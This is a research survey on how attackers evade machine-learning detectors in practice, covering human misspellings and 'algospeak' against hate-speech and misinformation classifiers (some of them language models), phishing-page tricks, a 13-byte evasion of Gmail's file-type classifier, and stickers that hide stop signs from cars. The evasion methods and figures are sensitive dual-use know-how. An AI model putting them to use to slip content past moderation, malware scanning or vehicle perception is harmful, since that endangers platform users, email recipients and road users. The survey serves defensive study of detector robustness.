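In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) later built a test set for hate-speech detectors from altered spellings that people had written online, and added a step in which people verified them. Researchers can use it to test whether software can restore the original spelling and whether a classifier understands the altered text without that help. Ye, Le and Lee report that the alterations differ in character from those in earlier, algorithm-generated datasets.

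### How human misspellings differ from machine-made ones

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with three programs that alter text by rules their designers devised. TextBugger imitates typing errors, for example by swapping letters or replacing them with their neighbours. VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug replaces characters with ones that look similar.

People alter text in more varied ways than machines do. They repeat letters, insert hyphens, replace letters with others that sound the same, and use capitals to add a meaning, as in "democRATs". A reader can usually still recognise the word by saying it aloud. This often doesn't work with machine-made errors, such as TextBugger's change of "dumb" to "dub", which is a different word.

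The researchers used each method to alter more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the altered words in 34 million comments on news sites. They also used each method to attack two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to recognise toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. An attack succeeded if it changed the label of a text that the model had classified correctly. They then repeated the attacks after cleaning the text with three programs, which removed accents, replaced look-alike characters with ordinary letters and corrected spelling. The success rates below are averages over the two models and three tasks.

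| Method | Altered words found in real comments | Attack success before cleaning | Attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 80% | 74% |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 81% | 66% |
| VIPER | 0.1% | 54% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.3% | 51% | 2% |

The first column favours ANTHRO by design, because ANTHRO takes its spellings from human comments while the other programs generate their own. Even so, the low figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug show that people rarely make the changes these programs produce. A classifier hardened against those changes would be prepared for very few of the altered spellings people write.

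The last column matters more to the operator of a filter. When a program alters text by one rule, another rule can easily undo the changes. VIPER fooled RoBERTa almost every time until the researchers removed accents, and it hardly ever fooled BERT, which removes them automatically. No single rule undoes the human spellings. Spelling correctors usually work from lists of common errors and look for words only a few edits away, so a writer can exceed that limit by repeating a letter a few more times.

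Online workers and professional annotators who compared the outputs of ANTHRO and TextBugger more often chose ANTHRO's as closer to the original meaning and more likely to be written by a human. Some explained that they had seen similar spellings on Reddit or YouTube.

ANTHRO's attacks are still much more systematic than an ordinary user's. The program finds the words that most affect the classifier's output, tries many human spellings of each, and keeps whichever lowers the classifier's confidence most. An experiment on Perspective, a commercial service that scores comments for toxicity, suggests that this search makes the attack much stronger. When the researchers altered half of each text with human spellings picked at random, Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82. When they searched for the best spellings from both ANTHRO and TextBugger, it fell to 0.12. Few people who post abuse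 can query a filter often enough to run such a search, so the smaller drop is probably closer to what happens on a platform.

### Algospeak

Social media users call language altered to get past moderation algorithms "algospeak". In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) define it as deliberately changing the form of what one says so that the intended audience can still understand it but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. People may change the spelling, sound, vocabulary or grammar, or replace words with images. Unlike an ordinary secret code, algospeak is not meant to keep other people from understanding it.

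This sets a limit on how far a speaker can go. Let d be the number of altered words in a sentence, U(d) the share of the audience that still understands it, and D(d) the probability that the filter detects it. Fillies and colleagues propose that a malicious speaker who wants the widest reach would

choose d to maximise U(d) × (1 − D(d))

They expect both U and D to fall along an S-shaped curve as d grows. For understanding, the curve is

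U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − b)))

where a determines how steeply the curve falls and b is the number of altered words at which half the audience is lost. An audience that shares a lot of background with the speaker has a higher b.

To measure the curves, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long. They had GPT-4o identify the words that contributed most to each sentence being classified as misinformation, and a researcher then altered those words, starting with the most influential. Applying seven strategies at five levels of alteration to each sentence gave 700 items. They tested seven language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-VL-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B.

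In the detection task, each model judged whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the understanding task, it tried to restore the altered words, and the researchers counted a sentence as understood if the restored sentence was at least 95% similar to the original. The table gives the estimated number of altered words at which each model failed on half the sentences, from the lowest model to the highest.

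| Strategy | Detection fails at | Understanding fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Paraphrase | 3.4 to over 5 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Emoji | 3.1 to over 5 | 0.8 to 4.3 |
| Spelling changed to form another known word | 3.0 to over 5 | 0.8 to over 5 |
| Abbreviation | 3.6 to over 5 | 0.8 to over 5 |
| Sound-alike spelling | 4.4 to over 5 | No reliable estimate |
| Spelling changed to form an unknown word | 4.7 to over 5 | No reliable estimate |

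GPT-4o-mini has the highest figure for code words, but the value is uncertain because the paper lists it as 3.7 in one table and 2.7 in another.

Code words were the most effective way to avoid detection, but they were also the hardest to understand. With one code word in a sentence, GPT-4o-mini restored the original word about 40% of the time. The fitted curve with the threshold of 2.7 implies that about 7% of such sentences escaped detection. The formula multiplies these two rates, which gives about 3% that were both understood and undetected. With four code words, 80% of the sentences escaped detection, but the curve for understanding was almost at zero.

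Simple misspellings did little to hide text from GPT-4o-mini, which could usually restore the words and still flagged over 80% of the sentences after five words had been changed into unknown words. Fillies and colleagues think this is because substitutions such as "3" for "e" are so well established that language models have learned them.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why that result seems to conflict with ANTHRO's success against BERT and RoBERTa. ANTHRO searched for the spellings that each classifier handled worst, whereas the algospeak researchers wrote their alterations without testing them against the detector. BERT and RoBERTa are also older and much smaller than most of the models in the later study. An operator who replaces such a classifier with a newer language model may find that ordinary misspellings cause less trouble, although neither study tested the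 two generations side by side.

The figures for understanding are weaker evidence than those for detection, because the test used a model instead of human readers and required it to recover the original words almost exactly. A good paraphrase can convey the whole meaning without revealing which words it replaced, so the low figures for paraphrase probably understate how well people would understand it. Code words are also easy to understand for a community that already uses them. The study covers one topic in English, and its researchers wrote all the items, so it does not establish how often people use each strategy.

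Fillies and colleagues suggest that moderators benefit from pushing harmful speech towards stricter codes, because a speaker must then teach the code to each new reader and will reach fewer people. Communities that already share a code are an exception. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, a 2026 paper on videos that promote eating disorders, describes a cycle in which platforms ban terms, users adopt altered spellings, and some then rely on pictures and sounds that members recognise and outsiders do not. Many of these pictures are ordinary, unaltered images. Their meaning comes from the community and changes with popular culture, so a picture that was innocuous when a classifier's training data was collected may have acquired a harmful meaning by the time someone posts it.

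## What do phishers, malware authors and network intruders change to avoid detection?

Phishers get past commercial detectors with changes about as simple as those in the banned adverts, such as stretching a logo or writing a company's name in a different style. Phishing uses a fake message or website to trick people into giving away passwords and other private data. The page has to look enough like a trusted brand to convince a victim and collect what the victim types. Malware authors and network intruders instead have to preserve a harmful function that usually nobody sees.

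### Pages that a phishing detector was unsure about

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether criminals use the gradient methods common in the research literature. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then asked a well-known security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector.

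Many phishing detectors judge pages by their appearance. As Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026) explain in *I can't recognize (yet)*, the detector usually takes a screenshot and compares the logo, or the whole page, with a reference list of trusted brands. If the page looks like PayPal's but its web address doesn't belong to PayPal, the detector flags it. If the page matches no brand on the list, the detector lets it through, because flagging every unfamiliar page would cause too many false alarms. A phisher therefore only has to stop the detector from recognising the brand, without making the page resemble anything else in particular.

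*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that treats a page as phishing if its confidence in a match is high and as harmless if its confidence is low. Pages with confidence in between go into a queue for human analysts, and the company uses them to improve the detector.

In July 2022, the detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues call these pages evasions because the detector didn't block them outright. They were partial successes for the phishers at best, since the detector flagged each one for human review.

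The vast majority of the 9,000 pages differed from everything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that the developers could not have predicted, so many of these pages may contain no adversarial perturbation. A page can differ from the training data because a phisher altered it to confuse a detector, built it carelessly, or copied a brand that had just redesigned its site.

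The researchers then examined a small subset of the remaining pages. They found simple tricks that phishers have known for decades, including the stretched logos and restyled company names, but found no evidence that anyone had used gradients. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which later researchers have reused.

### Missing logos and other simple changes

A much larger sample supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 15.7 million phishing addresses that security firms, banks and internet providers had reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. Their program loaded 6.1 million of the pages. They grouped the screenshots by appearance, discarded error pages and small groups, and took at most 1,000 pages from each remaining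 group so that a few heavily copied designs would not dominate. This left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands.

They retrained seven detectors so that all covered the same brands, then ran them on this collection. Performance was 20.7% lower than on the tidier datasets that researchers normally use. PhishZoo, which seemed to do best, caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of the legitimate pages in a separate test set.

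Ji and colleagues reviewed 6,000 of the detectors' failures by hand and describe three ways in which phishers get through:

- They exploit a step in the detector's procedure. For example, some detectors look for a login form, so a page without one may escape.
- They use logos or layouts that resemble harmless ones in the features that the detector computes.
- They make a simple visible change, such as recolouring the logo or removing it.

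One page in the collection imitated Facebook's login form but spelled the name in capitals and used another font. Removing a logo works because a detector that finds no logo can't identify the brand, so it has no web address to check. Some failures required no evasion by the phisher. The detectors' reference lists stayed fixed while companies changed their logos, so a faithful copy of a new logo could go unrecognised.

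The review does not always make clear whether a change was deliberate, because a page may lack a logo either because the phisher wanted to fool a detector or because they didn't bother to copy it. Because of how the 6,000 failures were sampled, they also show the variety of changes better than how often phishers make each one.

To test the changes under controlled conditions, Ji and colleagues altered the logos of 110 popular websites. They made some visible edits and computed some perturbations with full knowledge of a model. Both seriously weakened logo-based detectors, and the computed perturbations also transferred between detectors. Gradient methods would therefore work here, but a phisher who can get the same result by changing a colour has little need of them.

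The detectors that compare whole screenshots still flagged most altered pages, although they often named the wrong brand. Earlier tests rarely examined such differences between complete systems. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) point out that most of these tests attacked a single neural network inside a detector and never ran the detector from start to finish.

*Trend-spotting email techniques* (Microsoft, 2021) describes two phishing campaigns that used a similar trick, recreating Microsoft's logo of four coloured squares with a small table in the email's code. Recipients saw the logo, but the message contained no image file that a filter could compare with the original. The change left the phishers' payload intact, whereas a page with no logo may look less convincing.

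A phisher can also keep the detector from seeing the phishing page. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were then reported by recipients. They had to build special software to get past cloaking, in which a site shows its real content to victims and something else to visitors that look like automated scanners. The classifier may then correctly label the page it receives without protecting victims, who see a different page.

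### Pages that change after the screenshot

Anyone building a detector that works from a screenshot has to choose when the screenshot is taken. Yuan, Rado and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on visual phishing detectors and found that only three gave the waiting time, which was about two seconds. Ordinary web pages take 7.2 seconds to load on average. None of the papers tested what happens if a phisher deliberately delays parts of a page.

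The researchers made 880 altered versions of real phishing pages in which the logo appeared gradually, so that it was still incomplete when the detector took its screenshot. With a quarter of the logo visible, the detection rates of two leading detectors, PhishIntention and Phishpedia, fell from 100% to zero. A third, PhishLLM, still caught 30%. A fourth detector, which compares whole screenshots, seemed to resist the change, but the researchers traced this to a quirk of the test that a phisher could easily get around.

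The finished page has no δ to measure because every pixel matches the original. The perturbation is in the timing, which a limit on the size of pixel changes can't describe.

This was an experiment, so it doesn't establish that phishers delay their pages deliberately. Other researchers, who had worked with a security company, confirmed that the company faces similar rendering problems, but slow pages also cause those. The researchers also wrote a browser extension that looks for elements designed to appear late and warns the user.

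### Do the pages that fool the machine also fool people?

To succeed, a phishing page must fool the victim as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues reviewed 17 earlier studies of how people respond to phishing sites and found that none had used pages that had evaded a deployed machine-learning detector. So they obtained hundreds of such pages from the queue of the commercial detector described above and showed a selection to 126 people.

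The researchers didn't tell participants that the study was about phishing, since people who expect a fake look harder for one. They also checked that participants knew the brands. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as fakes.

The researchers chose both good and bad imitations, so the results don't show what share of evasive pages would deceive people. But they described most pages in the full set as "poorly crafted" and thought most people would probably have become suspicious. Many of the changes that confused the detector therefore also spoiled the deception, or appeared on a page that was unconvincing anyway. The dangerous pages for the company are the smaller number that fool both the detector and people.

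Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran a larger study with 470 participants, using the 100 published pages and others they had perturbed themselves. They concluded that such pages threaten people as well as detectors. Participants who often visited a brand's real site were worse at spotting the fakes, perhaps because familiarity made them less careful. A threat model therefore can't assume that a victim who knows the original well will be a strict observer.

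Yuan, Rado and colleagues also tested the delayed pages on 247 people, who trusted 70% of them and generally noticed something odd only when an element took more than three seconds to load fully. The 70% figure depends partly on how convincing the phishing pages were before they were altered, but it suggests that slow loading, which people see every day, arouses little suspicion.

### How thirteen bytes misdirected a malware scanner

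Malware authors have long produced many different-looking versions of the same program. They encrypt the code, replace pieces with others that do the same job, or pack it so that it unpacks itself only when run, although a detector can treat packing itself as a clue. This takes skill and time, because the changes must hide what the program does without breaking it.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found a shorter way around the malware scanners in Gmail, Google's email service. Gmail checks attachments in stages, since running every scanner on every file would be too slow:

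1. A fast check compares the file with the signatures of known malware.
2. If nothing matches, one or more classifiers work out the file's type.
3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDF documents.

Magika, one of the second-stage classifiers, is a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file. Google reports that adopting it sent 11% more files to specialised scanners. Its designers said they did not build it to resist attacks. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that doesn't check for malicious PDFs, and the attacker avoids the harder task of fooling the PDF scanner.

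Google had also published Magika with all its parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones, so the researchers had white-box access to part of a production system. They used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to replace and what to replace them with. Changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads, fooled it in 90% of cases.

The 90% applies to Magika, not to Gmail as a whole. The researchers report that they worked with Gmail staff to build proof-of-concept malware samples that passed every stage of the complete system. They sent these samples only to themselves, and they assumed that the attacker starts with new malware, which has no known signature.

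They then developed a defended version of the classifier that relies on a small set of secrets, so an attacker no longer has an exact copy to practise on. He has to send test files to the real system, or build the attack on a different model and hope it transfers. Against this version, an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail.

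The number of bytes an attacker must change is a poor measure of how safe Gmail now is. Nasr and colleagues accept that a malware author has no reason to keep it low, and they report it to measure the attack's difficulty and compare defences. An attacker could change more than 50 bytes, and one who can send many different versions may be content with a 20% success rate. The defence makes the attack harder, and the researchers claim no more than that. They want Magika to stop being the weakest part of the system.

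### Why network intruders have less to work with

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of an attack. Systems that use machine learning typically classify each connection by features such as its duration and how much data it carried. Two papers argue that gradient attacks on these systems are impractical: *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026).

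One reason is that the features depend on each other. Suppose an intruder is copying 20,000 bytes out of a company's network in 40 packets over 2 seconds. He calculates from the gradient that the connection would look harmless if it carried only 5,000 bytes per second and nothing else changed.

| Feature | Original connection | What the gradient asks for | What he gets by sending more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
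| Duration (seconds) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Packets | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bytes | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Average packet size (bytes) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Packets per second | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Bytes per second | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

No connection can have the features in the third column, because 20,000 bytes in 2 seconds is always 10,000 bytes per second. The list has six features, but the intruder controls only the packets, the bytes and the time. If he slows down, two other features also change, and either change might make the connection look more suspicious. Someone who edits an Android app faces the same kind of side effects.

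An attacker can cope with a change's side effects if he can test the change and see what happens, but a network intruder usually can't run such tests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that real attackers don't have a deployed model's gradients, and that operators don't design intrusion detection systems for outsiders to query. An intruder may not even learn that the system has detected him.

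An attacker may learn little even from a system he can reach. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' case studies, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block bulk activity, including the repeated attempts that a query-based attack needs. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The outcome depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. Research rarely considers such mixed systems. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 78 considered only deep learning.

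The 2023 paper adds that modern models change over time. A perturbation an intruder developed against last month's model may fail against the current one. The 2026 paper suggests that intruders would do better with blind perturbations, simple changes that require no knowledge of the model and no queries to it.

Neither paper offers much direct observation of intruders. The 2023 paper repeats the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients", but acknowledges that the work behind the slogan did not focus on network intrusion. The 2026 paper cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that intruders use gradients. That conclusion also supports the paper's own proposal, since it recommends a defence with less overhead than the usual ones and argues that their overhead is too high for a threat this unlikely.

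The argument in these papers depends on outsiders having no access to the intrusion detection model. Outsiders did have access to the model in Gmail's malware scanning, because Google had published it, though an observer might have assumed otherwise. Nasr and colleagues also had almost direct control over the bytes that Magika reads, and they could do all their searching on their own computers.

An intruder normally has none of these advantages. If a company built its detector on a published model, or if the intruder could buy the same product and test it in private, he would gain the first and the third. He would still have to produce traffic with consistent features, but he could search for a change that evades detection, as the attackers of the Android malware detector did. The claim that gradient attacks are impractical is therefore reasonable for a secret model that changes often, but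 not for intrusion detection in general.

### What the lack of observed gradient attacks can prove

Nasr and colleagues write that real adversaries have very rarely used gradients to harm a production system. But detectors miss successful evasions by definition, so researchers learn of them only if something else reveals them.

| Where researchers looked | How an evasion gets there |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Somebody notices it, identifies the cause and reports it |
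| The commercial detector's queue | The detector gives it a middling score |
| Ji and colleagues' collection | Somebody reports the page, it stays online long enough to load, and more than 20 screenshots look alike |
| Boulila and colleagues' emails | The recipient realises that the message is phishing and reports it |

The queue is a poor place to look for gradient attacks. A phisher who could compute the best perturbation would push the detector's confidence as low as possible, so the detector would treat the page as harmless and not queue it. The rule about 20 screenshots would also exclude a page that someone had optimised individually.

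Suppose an analyst inspects 100 random pages from a queue, can recognise any that a phisher made with gradients, and finds none. If such pages made up 3% of the queue, the chance of finding none would be just under 5%, so their true share of the queue is probably below 3%. But their share of all evasive pages could be much higher. If they were only a tenth as likely as other evasive pages to enter the queue, 3% of the queue would correspond to about 24% of all evasive pages. Nobody knows the real ratio, and the analyst can't work it out from finding none in the queue.

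Recognising such a page is difficult too. A faint perturbation can look like damage from image compression. A program could search through ordinary edits, such as changes to colours and fonts, for the one that works best, and the resulting page would look handmade. Apruzzese and colleagues call proving that nobody uses gradients a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is impossible to provide. They concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples.

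The evidence for simple tactics is much stronger because researchers have seen phishing pages that use them. In 2022, stretched logos and restyled names confused a commercial detector, though other tactics may also have evaded it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a public contest in 2021 to get phishing pages past a detector, where no successful evasion could go unseen. Contestants saw only the detector's outputs and had to use as few queries as possible. The first-placed team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the contestants were not criminals, and the scoring ignored the time they spent. Of the top four teams, the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last.

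## Do altered signs and other physical objects fool the whole system or only the classifier?

Researchers who put computed patterns on road signs have often fooled a detector tested on its own, but seldom a whole car. They have had more success making cars register signs that aren't there. A physical attack reaches the classifier through a camera or another sensor, which changes the perturbation. Before acting, the car also combines the classifier's outputs from many moments.

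### What a camera does to a perturbation

Early attacks on neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed numbers directly into the model. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested what happens when the input comes from a camera instead. They used full knowledge of a classifier to perturb images, printed the images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs.

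They compared the fast gradient sign method with two methods that take many small steps. The basic iterative method aims for any wrong label, while the least-likely-class method aims for the label the classifier gives the lowest probability. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when the ℓ∞ limit was 16 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each row comes from about 100 randomly chosen images.

| Method | Accuracy on the files | Accuracy on photographs of the prints |
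|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36% | 36% |
| Basic iterative | 28% | 49% |
| Least-likely class | 1% | 60% |

The method that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods produce subtler patterns, which a photograph is more likely to destroy. In a second test they used only images that had confidently fooled the classifier as files. Photographing these restored the correct label for 5% of the fast images and 88% of the least-likely-class images. When the limit on changes was 2 instead of 16, the figures rose to 50% and 93%, so fainter changes survived less often. In separate tests on files, changing the brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

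These were easy conditions, with the camera pointing almost straight at the page in normal indoor light. On a road, the distance keeps changing. In a simple camera, an object's width in pixels is

f × w / D

where f is the focal length measured in pixels, w is the object's real width and D is its distance. If f is 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide covers 150 pixels at 5 metres but only 19 at 40 metres. A speck 1 cm wide covers a quarter of a pixel at 40 metres, so the camera blends it into its surroundings.

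Attackers can prepare for this by optimising a single pattern over many simulated sizes, angles and backgrounds, but a pattern made for every distance may be weaker at most of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, optimised one stop-sign attack for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide and again for signs 30 to 416 pixels wide. In simulation, the version for the narrower range succeeded in 71% of cases on average and the version for the wider range in 52%.

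All this favours large, strong patterns that the camera can still resolve. They also tend to cover only part of the scene, because an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't repaint the sky behind it. These limits can make a model look safer than it is. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested software that plans a car's path. Patches designed for physical use lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, but the same planner did much worse under digital perturbations. The paper therefore attributes the small drop to the limits on the patch rather than to general robustness.

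### Faint attacks through a physical channel

A physical attack can be inconspicuous if the attacker can predict the channel well. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024) give an example from underwater sound in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*. They distinguish logical access, where the attacker edits the classifier's input directly, from physical access, where the attacker can only influence what the sensor picks up.

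In one simulation, a submarine passes an underwater detector while an attacker plays an interfering sound from a nearby loudspeaker. The detector turns the sound it receives into a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and an image classifier decides whether a submarine is present. The attacker can't set the spectrogram's pixels directly, so they must predict how both sounds will travel through the water and what the detector will receive. They can also use only the frequencies that the loudspeaker can produce.

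Three classifiers were right 96% to 98% of the time without interference. With it, two were always wrong and the third was right about once in 800 recordings. The interfering sound was 10 times weaker than the submarine's in one example and nearly 20 times weaker in another, and the altered spectrograms looked almost the same as the originals.

This simulation greatly favored the attacker, however. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters, nothing moved, and Bassett and colleagues computed a separate sound for each recording, taking its background noise into account. A real attacker would have to choose the sound before knowing the noise. The researchers leave developing an attack that works in any noise to future work.

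### Why not knock the sign over?

Even if a sticker computed to fool a classifier still works when seen through a camera, an attacker may have a better option. Gilmer and colleagues consider someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Making a subtle adversarial stop sign takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not transfer to the car's model. Knocking the sign over, which people already do, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of a different one.

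Designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, since wind blows signs down and some junctions lack signs they should have. They also have to deal with people wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists tiny perturbations but is worse at reading ordinary signs.

The argument is strong for an attacker who wants to disable one sign once, but weaker for one who needs deniability or a repeatable effect. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help with both. Any driver can see and report a fallen sign, while a sign that people can still read but cars can't might stay in place much longer.

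Deniability matters even more for false signs. An attacker could display a copy of a real stop sign, but people would recognise it. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use an image generator to make posters that look like logos or graffiti to people but that recognition systems identify as traffic signs. They argue that such a poster looks legal, arouses little suspicion and could go on a T-shirt or the back of a van.

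Disguising an adversarial object can make the attack less effective. When Ma and colleagues tested an earlier image-generation method, detectors reported a stop sign in 46% of cases if the object carried the word "STOP" and in 15% if it didn't. Their own method reached 83% without the word in the same test.

Some attackers might want to keep controlling a car, which a fallen sign wouldn't let them do. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of a self-driving car and displays patterns that steer it towards a destination he chooses. He changes the patterns as the victim's car moves, and he obeys traffic rules so that both cars stay within them. The researchers report high success rates in a driving simulator and also tested the attack on a small model car. These motives are plausible, but researchers imagined them, whereas vandalised signs are common.

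### From missed detections to a missed stop

A car can still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in many video frames, because most driving systems have a tracker that keeps a record of an object for a short time after the detector loses it. To make the car run the sign, the attack must leave the tracker with no record of it when the car reaches its minimum braking distance, since failures after that point come too late to have an effect.

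Wang, Luo and colleagues tested three published sign-hiding attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) against four detectors. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They fed these detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the best attack had a 71% success rate against its detector.

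In their results for SIB, a car travelling at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop. The detector still found the altered sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, when the car had room to stop.

The 71% also overstates the sticker's effect. It is the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged across nine distance ranges. The detector never found an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres either, and a sign with no sticker would score 66% on the same measure.

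Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on distances between first detection and braking. They gave more weight to signs that appear small in the image, because a car at constant speed records many more frames while the sign is far away. On average, the share of trials in which the car ran the sign rose by about 70 percentage points. For FTE against one detector at 35 mph, that share rose from 0% to 100%, while the success rate against the detector alone rose from 41% to 62%.

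The original attacks did cause failures in some systems. With a different tracker and gentler braking, FTE made the car fail to stop at the sign in half of the runs. A car that brakes more gently must start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. A T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians already caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs before the redesign.

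*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware with the whole control loop running. It also cites an attack by Sato and colleagues that did affect a complete system. Their patches on the road surface made a lane-keeping system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react.

### Tests on commercial cars

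Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. The cars came from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, but they don't identify the models individually. They didn't know the cars' internals, so they computed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars.

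They put the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so the tests didn't measure whether the car braked.

They also tested whether each car stores detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept displaying the sign until the right point on the road. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds.

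| Car and sign | Remembers the sign? | Hiding attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, and both worked on all three drives. The original papers reported an average success rate of 52% when they transferred the attacks to other models. FTE had the highest reported rate, at 90%, but failed on every car.

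Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the memory may be a major reason for the low success rate, since one detection at any point on the approach defeats a hiding attack. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks, and it didn't protect the one car that was fooled. The attacks may have transferred badly to most of the cars' detectors.

Three drives per combination is also too few to rule out an attack that works half the time, since it would fail on all three drives in one case out of eight. The researchers estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four of those brands.

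### Why it is easier to add a sign than to hide one

If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a real sign from it is harder and fooling it with a fake one is easier. Suppose the car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and remembers the sign after a single detection. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time must work at all 20 chances, so it succeeds on about 12% of drives (0.9^20). A poster that passes for a stop sign 10% of the time has to work only once, so it succeeds on about 88% of drives (1 − 0.9^20). To hide the sign on 90% of drives, the sticker would have to work about 99.5% of the time at each chance.

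Real video frames are not independent. Two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same view in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the attack always succeeded in all 20 frames or failed in all 20, the success rates would be the same as for a single frame, 90% for hiding and 10% for the false sign. The rates for a real approach fall between these and the rates for independent frames.

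Wang, Xie and colleagues use fewer and longer moments in their own model. They divide the approach into segments, each lasting as long as the car needs to memorise a sign. The number of segments is

m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs. If f₁ to fₘ are an attack's success rates in the segments, the model gives

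hiding succeeds: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

a false sign succeeds: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

One second in view was enough for the cars that had a memory. The researchers estimate that a sign is in view for at least 2 to 5 seconds at normal speeds, so they use 2 to 5 segments in their numerical analysis. If both kinds of attack work half the time in each of 5 segments, hiding succeeds on 3% of approaches and the false sign on 97%. At the rates in the example with 20 chances, however, 5 segments are too few for the false sign to succeed more often than hiding.

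| Independent chances | Hiding, at 90% per chance | False sign, at 10% per chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

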